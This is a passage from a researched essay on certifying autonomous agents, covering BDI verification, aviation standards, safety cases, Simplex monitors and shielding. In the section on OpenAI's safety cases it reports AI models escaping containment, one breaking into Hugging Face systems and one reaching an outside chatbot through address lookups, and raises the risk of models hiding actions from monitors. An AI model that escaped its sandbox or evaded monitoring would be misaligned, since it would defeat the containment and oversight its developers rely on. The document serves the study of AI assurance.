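The best-known argument that hand-written knowledge loses to general methods is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but eventually stops producing gains. In his account, search and learning then overtake these programs because they are general methods that can use more computing power. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

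Driving and air combat fit this pattern, as do the limitations that agent researchers concede in their own systems. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, describe traditional agents as controllable but limited, because people have to add all the intelligence manually and may leave out knowledge the agent later needs. Botti agrees that classical agents had trouble acquiring knowledge and being flexible.

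The cases in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* all have a clear measure of success, and a program can win at Go without an explanation of how it does so. Certification, however, requires somebody to justify a machine's decisions before it goes into service. The essay is therefore good evidence about which method will perform better, but it provides no evidence that the better performer will be easier to trust.

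Encoding knowledge by hand also takes more work in open settings. Aviation already had its Rules of the Air, but no comparable rulebook covers everything an office worker might ask an assistant to do. The effort of encoding knowledge explains why the research program failed to expand into general-purpose software much better than it explains slow adoption in aviation, where regulators demand explicit procedures anyway.

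### Weak perception

Before 2012, a robot often couldn't recognize what its rules referred to, so even a verified agent might choose correctly from false beliefs.

Weak perception held back robotics as a whole, but it was not the main obstacle for rule-based agents, because removing it did not create a demand for BDI languages. Once networks could supply better beliefs, some companies spent several years building vehicles that combined learned perception with hand-written decisions, but they generally wrote those decisions in ordinary programming languages. Weak perception also can't explain why so few software agents used BDI languages, since an agent that handles orders or messages doesn't need to interpret camera images.

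### Benchmarks that reward performance

ImageNet measured each entry's error rate, and the AlphaDogfight Trials recorded each program's wins and losses. Such scores let researchers show progress quickly and funders compare results. A proof that an agent never taxis without permission doesn't improve these scores, and the restrictions that make the proof possible may lower them.

The head-on attacks in the dogfights show what can happen when a contest omits a rule that matters in practice. Still, aircraft manufacturers answer to certifiers, who ask for evidence of safety, so no benchmark forced them to ignore verification. Benchmarks probably did more to draw researchers and students toward machine learning than to decide what industry bought.

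### Hardware and funding

Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had the main ideas behind deep networks decades before they had suitable machines. Graphics processors, which companies developed for video games, happened to be good at the calculations neural networks need. Hooker compares a 2012 experiment that used 16,000 conventional processor cores to recognize objects such as cats with one a year later that did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

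This explains why neural networks succeeded when they did. It explains the failure of BDI agents less convincingly, because they had suitable hardware all along. A BDI program uses only a small part of an ordinary processor's capacity. Model checking could have used more computing power, but the number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no percept, so hardware that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more percepts.

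Public funding for verifiable autonomy continued, and both the Verifiable Autonomy project and the Verifiability Node began after deep learning had taken off. But companies that expected to profit from neural networks started spending sums that no research council could match, and they hired many of the people who might have worked on other methods.

### What the counts can settle

Agent research grew during the rise of deep learning, but much more slowly than machine learning did. AAMAS, the field's conference, received 1,455 full papers for 2026, about 50% more than its previous record, according to its *Last Call for Workshop and Competition Proposals*. NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, received about 1,470 in 2012 and more than 21,000 in 2025.

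Much of this growth was outside rule-based agents. AAMAS reported that a workshop on adaptive and learning agents was among the most popular in 2026, with over 170 participants. The long-running workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, where many BDI researchers publish, focused on hybrid agent architectures that year.

People who build agents for a living have also become much easier to find. *Designing agent systems* had 25 responses, whereas *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people actively building agents in 26 fields and interviewed 20 teams that had deployed them. The surveys recruited people in different ways, so the numbers don't measure growth exactly.

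These counts show that there was no thriving BDI industry for deep learning to displace, and that deep learning did not end agent research more broadly. They can't separate the effect of hardware from that of the effort needed to write knowledge by hand, since either would have made learning grow faster after 2012. They also include agent papers of every kind, so they don't show how much work on verified agents rose or fell.

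The evidence on timing and on what developers built favors two causes together. BDI languages offered programmers too little before 2012, and afterward learned systems could do things that nobody had managed to write as rules. Hardware and money made the shift to learned systems faster and larger. Weak perception and benchmarks also contributed, but neither explains why engineers who did write rules preferred ordinary code.

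### "Reinventing the wheel"

By 2025, language models had made "agent" a fashionable word again, and researchers who had studied agents for decades objected that newcomers were ignoring their work. Botti argues that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for intelligent agents and "multiagentic AI" for multi-agent systems. IBM, for example, explained agentic AI by describing a house in which separate agents control the heating, lights and appliances to save energy. This is an ordinary multi-agent system. Botti praises what language models can do but expects their users to repeat old mistakes, such as building agents that can't communicate with those from other suppliers.

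In a discussion published by AIhub (2025), Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University described a recent paper in which language models assign tasks to one another by contract. Other researchers had introduced this method in 1980 as Contract Net. Kraus said that reading the earlier work would have given the later researchers more time for more interesting questions.

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa et al. (2025) tried to measure the neglect. They complain, among other things, that language-model agents usually take turns or run separately in parallel. Agents in a real multi-agent system act at their own pace, so one may receive new data before it has finished processing the last batch. They found only 22 works that modeled or discussed such asynchronous interaction, compared with a list of more than 1,400 papers on language-model agents. The subject matters for reliability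 because the race condition that stopped Remote Agent was a fault of this kind.

They also object that most of these agents communicate in ordinary language. "A car is coming" might be information, a warning or an order. Older agent languages removed this ambiguity by labeling each message as a statement, a request or a promise. In Dignum and Dignum's example, someone hoping to avoid a visitor has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should look up the time, not ask the visitor and explain who wants to know. Traditional agents could use different message types to distinguish a request to look up the time from a request to ask the visitor.

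La Malfa and colleagues themselves set out the obvious reply to some of this criticism. Most commercial systems use a central program that gives each model its task, and developers find that this works without any theory of social behavior. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University went further in the AIhub discussion, saying that many so-called agents are just computer programs that call a language model several times. If so, their developers have little need for forty years of research on negotiation, and their only mistake is calling the programs agents.

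Agent researchers also accept part of the blame. Dignum and Dignum write that their community "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work". La Malfa and colleagues, including Michael Wooldridge, one of the field's most prominent researchers, addressed their criticism to machine learning researchers by publishing it at NeurIPS. Wooldridge was more welcoming in his AAMAS keynote abstract, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026). He notes that Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, which divides a research problem among several agents, has the structure that researchers envisaged decades ago.

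Very little of the debate concerns verification. Botti discusses definitions, architectures, communication standards and coordination, but says almost nothing about proof. Dignum and Dignum say that unpredictable components prevent developers from verifying a system, and they mention formal verification among the traditions to build on. But they leave verification out of their ten-row table of what agent research can offer, which includes voting, trust, negotiation and game theory. La Malfa and colleagues mention verification mainly in a contrast with older research, although they also recommend formal planners and models that let researchers analyze what states a system might reach.

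The two topics overlap where the older concepts would give a program something to check. In *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, a slide for a 2026 workshop panel, Chopra contrasts formal protocols and "hard guardrails" with natural language and "soft guardrails". A program can test whether a message obeys a formal protocol, whichever kind of agent sent it, but it has to interpret a paragraph of ordinary English before it can test whether the paragraph was a promise. Dignum and Dignum similarly suggest keeping a traditional agent in charge and using a language model for particular steps, so that the agent can check each result.

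In the AIhub discussion, Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol suggested that narrower agents might be easier to verify. Dietterich replied that making each component narrow enough to reason about is "almost the only way we can hope to prove the correctness of the system". Fisher had reached much the same conclusion in 2014, when he said that the rational agent should be as small as possible. But users value language-model agents because they are broad. Adopting the old vocabulary of beliefs, goals and protocols would not remove that conflict, since a developer can label part of a prompt "beliefs" without any guarantee that the model will act on it.

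## What it got right about assurance, judged by current practice

Few developers adopted the Liverpool group's languages, but its studies also contained a view of what a reviewer should see before approving an autonomous machine. Aviation regulators now have to settle the same question for neural networks. The group's view amounts to five claims, any of which could be false of a particular machine:

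1. A reviewer can point to the component that makes the decisions that matter, and can examine it separately from the rest.
2. That component has to satisfy properties that come from rules people already follow.
3. The program that the reviewer checks is the program that will run.
4. The developer has written down what the argument assumes about the sensors, the actuators and the surroundings, so that somebody can test it.
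5. The machine records its reasons in a form that an investigator can read.

The agent that Webster's team checked against the Rules of the Air met the first three. It only partly met the fourth, because the researchers listed many assumptions but nobody then tested them.

### Laws, guidance and drafts

Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three terms. Regulations are rules from a recognized authority. Certification is an independent body's finding that a system complies with them. Standards are documents, usually from a panel of experts, about how to prove compliance. They add that certification is a legal judgment, so the law treats a certified machine as "safe enough", but this does not guarantee that it is safe.

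In December 2026, little of what authorities had written about learned systems was binding:

- The EU AI Act is law. Its duties for high-risk systems include risk management, automatic logging and human oversight, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
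- The Act reaches aircraft through the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the high-risk duties. Comments closed in March, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency has yet to answer them. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular fields of aviation.
- EASA's concept papers are guidance. The 2024 issue covers AI that assists people or works with them. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of the next issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can run with little or no human intervention.
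- The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. It sets out principles and contains no detailed certification rules.
- ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aircraft, is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it, were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists a target of December 31.
- IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is finished, but compliance is voluntary.

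EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and took another five years to address symbolic AI, the category that includes the BDI agents the Liverpool group had designed for certification.

### A neural network that recommends an altitude

Manufacturers don't have to wait for these documents, because both authorities can agree on requirements for a single product. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how Collins Aerospace tried this with the FAA. Collins used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. The pilot makes the decision, so this function has design assurance level D. The levels run from A, for items whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for items with no effect on safety.

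Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and procedure. The FAA then approved a method for showing that the function complies with existing requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can accommodate machine learning. The case supports that conclusion for a minor advisory function, but it is weak evidence about a network that controls the aircraft.

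The usual checks on aircraft software work badly for neural networks. Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests run. A neural network uses all its neurons to some degree on every input, so one test can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing. Engineers also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but nobody can do that with a network's weights.

EASA's substitute is learning assurance, the planned, systematic work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process. Developers must document how they chose and labeled the data, keep separate data for testing, and show that the model performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. The draft standard takes a similar approach, but the FAA is concerned that it emphasizes the development process over the model installed in the aircraft. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for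 the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the inputs it could receive. On this point the FAA is closer to the Liverpool group, which checked finished programs regardless of how the programmers had written them.

### Certifying in layers

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, proposed matching the evidence to the kind of decision. Their framework has three layers:

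- The reactions layer handles continuous control, such as holding an altitude. Engineers can check it with their usual methods for control software.
- The rules layer handles behavior that regulations already specify. Engineers can model check it, as the Liverpool group did with the Rules of the Air.
- The principles layer handles cases in which the rules conflict, don't apply or would cause harm. It needs ranked priorities, like those of the aircraft that had to choose what to hit when its brakes failed.

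Human operators have traditionally supplied the third layer, so certifiers have little experience of assessing it in software.

EASA classifies systems by how much the person using them still does. At level 1 the AI assists, at level 2 it cooperates with people who oversee it, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no intervention. These levels indicate how much depends on the system, whereas the three layers of the 2021 framework indicate which method could check each part of it. The framework is hard to apply to a single network that steers a car and also decides when to cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist, because the network spans all three layers and a reviewer can't separate them to get the evidence each one needs.

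Certification also happens at one point in time, but machines and their surroundings keep changing. Fisher and colleagues point out that current practice often assumes engineers can identify a fixed set of hazards in advance. In 2018 they proposed "self-certifying" systems, which check whether they are still within the limits of their regulatory approval. Such a system would have a safety model, extracted from the certification evidence, and a self model that describes how each component should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second starts reporting 10 times, the agent can alert the operator, change the mission or rely on another sensor. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is often harder to detect.

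The name is misleading because the machine would not certify itself, but only detect that its approval might no longer apply and try to stop the problem from getting worse. Regulators are now also concerned about problems that emerge after approval. EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect falling performance and changes in the data once a system is in service, although the monitoring need not be part of the machine.

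### Safety cases in aviation

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Arkin's team proposed the same kind of argument for weapons. The main claim might be that an unmanned aircraft will not collide with other traffic. That claim would depend on several smaller ones: the sensor detects other aircraft in time, the agent responds to every warning, and the resulting turn leaves enough distance. Flight tests could support the first, model checking the second, and simulation the third. A proof about an agent is therefore evidence for one part of the argument, and a reviewer can accept it while rejecting another part.

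Aviation needs arguments of this kind because its safety targets are too strict to confirm by testing alone. Fisher and colleagues cite a typical limit for catastrophic failures of less than one in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Manufacturers instead analyze how components could fail and show that they followed accepted standards for design and software. An authority that can refuse approval examines the claims and evidence, though manufacturers don't always call the result a safety case.

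### OpenAI's argument for its own models

AI companies have started to borrow the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

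OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026) describes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and release, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The four kinds of safeguard are training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on the model's good behavior during research, so at that stage it depends mainly on containment and monitoring.

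| | Aircraft | OpenAI's frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Catastrophic failures will be rarer than one in a billion flight hours | If one safeguard fails, another will prevent or limit the harm, or alert people in time to intervene |
| Evidence | Failure analysis, tests against requirements, records of development | Tests of behavior, attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out, monitoring results |
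| Reviewer | A public authority that can refuse approval | The company and its board, with some outside testing |

OpenAI's claim does not specify a failure rate, so it is hard to say what would refute it. Two incidents in 2026 partly test it. In July, a model in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped its containment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. One of its routes to the internet was an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI then strengthened its containment, but on September 20 an agent in training got out through the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

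The monitoring system flagged the problem within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. The September incident gives the layered argument some support, because monitoring caught what containment had missed. But the layers may not fail independently, because a model skilled enough to escape containment may also be better at hiding its actions from a monitor.

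AI assurance differs most from aviation in who reviews the argument. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The people who decide whether to delay are therefore the ones a delay would hurt. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will examine its models and safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program appears much more restrictive. These assessors work at OpenAI's invitation, whereas an aircraft manufacturer needs the regulator's consent.

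### How the five claims fare for learned systems

The Liverpool group separated the decision-maker so that it could check the important decisions. Aviation has adopted the principle of separation, but uses it to keep those decisions away from neural networks. EASA will at first accept no machine learning in items at levels A or B, and the first edition of the draft standard will cover only levels C and D. The standard treats a network and the software that prepares its data as a "machine learning constituent", which engineers verify as a unit before adding it to the aircraft. General-purpose models have no separate decision-maker, because the same network interprets a request, chooses what to do and writes the commands. OpenAI can put a barrier around the whole model, but it has no smaller component to give a reviewer.

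Regulators have adopted a weaker form of deriving properties from existing rules. One principle of the FAA's roadmap is to avoid personifying AI, which fits poorly with agents described as having "beliefs" and "intentions". But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the same principle requires applicants to trace an AI system's decisions to requirements, and a BDI agent is well suited to that. For a neural network, the requirement usually becomes a level of performance on representative data, so a rule such as "never taxi without permission" becomes an acceptable error rate. The altitude function was an easy case because the algorithm it replaced could presumably supply the right answers, but most tasks that need machine learning have no such algorithm.

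The practice of checking what will run has also survived in a weaker form. Both authorities are starting with models that stop learning before they enter service, which avoids the problem that Soar agents had when a new rule invalidated an old proof. EASA also expects developers to show that a model behaves the same after they convert it to run on an aircraft's computer, and to reassess it if that computer changes. These requirements make it likely that the tested model is the one that flies. However, the evidence for a network is mostly a sample, without the exhaustive coverage that AJPF gave for small agents, although EASA is exploring formal methods as a supplement.

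Aviation has most fully adopted the practice of stating assumptions about the environment, and has improved on it. Developers must define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and EASA suggests that authorities also ask what the system should not be used for. The Liverpool studies listed their assumptions, but a manufacturer now also has to show that its data cover the domain and that somebody will notice if conditions change. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable domain because users may ask it for almost anything. OpenAI can state narrower assumptions about containment, but July's escape showed that at least one of them was false.

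Nobody has made learned systems record the reasons for their actions, although recording events is now a common requirement. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, and EASA wants recorded data for monitoring and accident investigation. Such logs can show what a network received and what it did. EASA's guidance also mentions techniques for explaining results, such as heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a result, and EASA expects additional safety measures where developers can't fully explain the model. OpenAI can monitor the reasoning that a language model writes down, but that reasoning may not be what produced the action.

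The research program had more influence on IEEE 7001, because Winfield chaired the group that wrote it and Dennis was a member. The standard defines levels of transparency for users, certifiers, accident investigators and others. For users, one level requires the system to explain what it has just done, and the next requires it to answer questions about what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

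The nuclear rover of Luckcuck and colleagues is designed to answer both kinds of question, and it shows where researchers still favor the original approach. All the rover's information passes through a "central executive", which contains the BDI agent and a component that builds explanations. Suppose an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint. The agent tests the instruction without moving the rover, finds that no plan allows it, and reports that the waypoint is closer to a drum of radioactive waste than the rover is allowed to go. An inspector could test each safety rule this way before the software controlled a real robot, and AJPF could check the same code exhaustively.

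The nuclear industry has reasons to accept the extra work. Its sites have explicit safety rules and a limited range of tasks, and staff from Britain's nuclear regulator helped write an earlier set of principles under which autonomous components "should be as transparent and verifiable as possible". However, Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system they designed. The agent would need changes before it could test an instruction without carrying it out, and existing tools for answering "why" questions mostly produce explanations that suit programmers better than plant workers.

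## Run-time monitors and shields around learned controllers

The nuclear rover can explain its decisions because a programmer wrote its plans. A neural network has no such plans to examine, but engineers can still use one in a dangerous setting if they add a simpler component that can overrule it, and verify that component instead of the network. The Liverpool group, by contrast, verified the component that makes the decisions.

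### A backup that can still recover

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in 2001. Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a developer has a slow sorting program that is provably correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The developer can run the fast one and check that its output is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. A small verified component also stops the fast program from adding or deleting items. The result is always correct, regardless of how the fast program works, and would be even if a person sorting by hand took its place.

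Controllers are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to ask only whether the verified backup could still recover after the command. The states from which it could are called the recoverable region. At each step:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If that state is in the recoverable region, the machine carries out the command.
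4. If not, the backup takes over.

Suppose that a learned controller is driving a car at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle. The backup can brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take half a second to respond. The distance the car needs is:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

The backup has to take over before the gap falls below 50 m, so the monitor must check one step ahead. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second and the gap is now 53 m. If the learned controller commands a constant speed, the gap at the next check will be 51 m and the car will need 50 m to stop, so the monitor allows the command. If the controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the gap will be slightly under 51 m but the faster car will need 51.4 m, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup brakes.

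The backup is safe because, once the brakes respond, the gap and the remaining stopping distance shrink at the same rate. A car that has enough room when it starts to brake will have enough until it stops. For more complicated machines, *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses barrier certificates to find the recoverable region. These are mathematical functions that prove, in a similar way, that a machine under the backup's control can't cross from safe states into unsafe ones.

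All of this depends on the braking figure. The table shows what happens if the backup takes over at exactly 50 m but the road is slippery or the brakes are worn.

| Actual braking | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 50 m | Stops in time |
| 4 m/s² | 60 m | Hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 90 m | Hits the obstacle at 14.1 m/s |

The monitor and the backup would both have worked as their designers verified. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge this weakness in *RSimplex*. Simplex protects against faulty software, but a physical failure can change how the machine responds, and the original design may not work for the damaged machine. The designer could assume the worst plausible braking, 2.5 m/s², but the backup would then interrupt the learned controller 90 m from every obstacle, usually unnecessarily.

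Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and performs better. The secondary one, the backup, uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years, and the evidence for it was mainly that record. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle. For a formal guarantee, Sha requires proof that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup always runs in time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

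### Computing a shield

An engineer using Simplex has to supply a backup controller and work out the states from which it can recover, while shielding computes the safe actions automatically from a specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed shielding for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), because a program may act dangerously while it is still learning.

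One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. The program controls the inlet valve and has to learn how to save energy. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out each second regardless. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each change. The developers build the shield in four steps:

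1. They write the specification in temporal logic. The tank must never run dry or overflow, □(level > 0) ∧ □(level < 100), and further formulas express the three-second rule.
2. They write an abstract model of the tank. It contains the possible flows but nothing about energy use, which the program has to learn for itself.
3. Software combines the two into a safety game. The environment chooses any change in level that the model allows, and the controller chooses whether to open or close the valve. The software finds the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.
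4. In each state, the shield permits only those actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

The third step lets the shield account for future water levels. If the valve opens at 94 liters, it must stay open for three seconds, and the level could rise to 96, 98 and then 100. At 93 liters, it could reach only 99. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 liters, even though the tank is not yet in danger. It also blocks closing the valve below 4 liters, because the tank could lose 3 liters before the valve can open again.

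Developers can put the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. If the shield replaces actions, developers must also decide what reward to assign to the forbidden action. They can penalize it, or they can give it the reward the replacement earned, in which case the learner has no reason to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield must stay on after training either way. If the shield is removed, a controller trained with it may even be more dangerous than one trained without it.

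The shield provably prevents every violation and blocks an action only when necessary. Both guarantees assume that the model covers everything the real tank can do. If the tank springs a leak and loses 2 liters a second, the game counts this as a win for the controller, because the controller is only required to handle tanks that fit the model. Taken literally, the construction permits every action from that point on. A developer would need to add an alarm or a safe default for this case.

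### What the experiments showed

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on four kinds of task in 2017.

| Task | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a small grid | Avoid walls and a moving opponent, and don't linger on bombs | Only the unshielded robots broke the rules |
| Simulated car circling a block | Never hit a wall | The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, and the shielded one never crashed |
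| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not needlessly | The shielded program had no violations and scored about the same |
| Water tank | The rules above | Both versions found the best policy, and the shielded one found it sooner |

Heavy penalties for unsafe actions were not a substitute for a shield. On one of the grids, an unshielded robot trained with them never reached the scores of the others. Shields could also speed up learning, because the robot learned from both the action it proposed and the one that replaced it.

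These tasks made perception easy for the shields. The *Seaquest* player saw only pixels, but its shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on sensors, and a wrong oxygen reading could make the shield permit a fatal dive. The grid robots' shields also had exact models of their worlds.

The problems were also small. Each shield for the grids, car and tank took two seconds or less to compute, and the tank's game had 602 states. In general, a shield can have as many states as the number in the model multiplied by the number in the specification. If one shield had to coordinate two such tanks, the game could have about 362,000 states (602²). With three tanks, it could have about 218 million. Developers can avoid some of this growth by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, as they did with energy use, and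 by building separate shields for requirements that don't interact. These methods don't prevent the growth when a single requirement involves many moving objects at once.

Later researchers tried to use the shield less often. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines shields with verification of the network itself, so that the shield has to be active only where the network might act unsafely. Other researchers enlarge Simplex's recoverable region while the machine is running. When a command would take the machine outside the known region, their software calculates whether the backup could still recover, which avoids some unnecessary takeovers. Both approaches still require someone to provide a model of the machine. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main downside of shielding and argue that it is unavoidable, because without a model there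 is no way to determine which actions are unsafe.

### A standard for aircraft

Aircraft engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International first approved a standard for it in 2017, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The current edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It applies to a "complex function", meaning any component that has not gone through the usual aerospace development process, and one of its appendixes describes a machine-learning autopilot. Four other components surround the complex function, and the manufacturer has to develop these to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires:

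- The input manager checks incoming data, for instance by rejecting impossible values and comparing sensors.
- The safety monitor decides whether the complex function may stay in control.
- The recovery function is the backup.
- The switch connects exactly one of them to the aircraft at any time.

The standard distinguishes between a boundary that the aircraft must never cross and an earlier threshold at which the monitor acts. In the car example, the boundary is contact with the obstacle and the threshold is a gap of 50 m. The designer has to account for every delay between the two, from reading the sensors to completing the recovery. Setting the threshold too early causes false alarms, and ASTM warns against "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth.

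A system is protected only where its monitor can detect the danger and its recovery function can deal with it. If a terrain map covers a whole country but the recovery maneuver works only above a certain speed, an aircraft flying below that speed has no protection anywhere on the map. The standard requires designers to work out this coverage and to use the system only within it.

Much of the appeal for manufacturers is that they can change the complex function after certification without repeating most of the certification work. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the standard to neural networks and recommends formally verifying the surrounding architecture. The network "may still contain surprises", but they should not affect safety. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of tracing requirements through a network's weights,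 as long as a simple monitor can recognize the danger. It helps much less when the network misreads a camera image and the monitor depends on the same image.

### Pulling up before the ground

The standard's worked example is automatic ground-collision avoidance, in which the pilot is the complex function. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or become disoriented, and fly a working aircraft into the ground. The system predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, pulls up, and returns control once the path is clear.

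The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the version on the F-16, called Auto GCAS. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to accidents of this kind. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of such accidents and has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of the survivors, a trainee who had passed out under high g-forces.

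Air Combat Command's requirements for the system list avoiding unnecessary activation ahead of preventing collisions. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would not tolerate a system that kept pulling them up.

Auto GCAS provides the best evidence that a run-time monitor can save lives in service. The conditions suit it, since the ground doesn't move, engineers know how an F-16 climbs, and the requirement is easy to state. The counts also leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they don't confirm the 98% figure.

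### Learned pilots in the X-62A

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that learned pilots first flew a real fighter aircraft in December 2022. They flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 based at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It had made 21 test flights in the program by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and that month it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the flights progressed from defensive maneuvers to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in just over a second, and a half-second delay like the car's would have taken up almost half of that time.

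The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's "safety trip" system with letting the team update a learned pilot and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. The ASTM standard is meant to give manufacturers the same benefit.

Safety pilots were also on board and could switch the software off, but AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that they never had to take over. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, because even if all 21 flights had used identical software, a record of no takeovers would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with takeovers being needed on up to 13% of flights. Defense News's *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials described the purpose as showing they could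 test such software safely, and that they declined to say how often it had won. In Breaking Defense (2024), the test pilot school's commandant, James Valpiani, was concerned that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The safeguards had made the experiments acceptable, but approval for routine use requires a higher standard.

### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

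Little of this work came from research on BDI agents. Simplex grew out of control engineering and fault-tolerant software, where programmers already checked outputs before using them and kept a backup program. Shielding came from reactive synthesis, a branch of formal methods that generates controllers automatically from specifications. Both shielding and the Liverpool group's work use temporal logic, but none of the 24 works that Alshiekh and colleagues cite is about BDI agents. Arkin's ethical governor also vetoes proposed actions, but it doesn't calculate which future states are recoverable.

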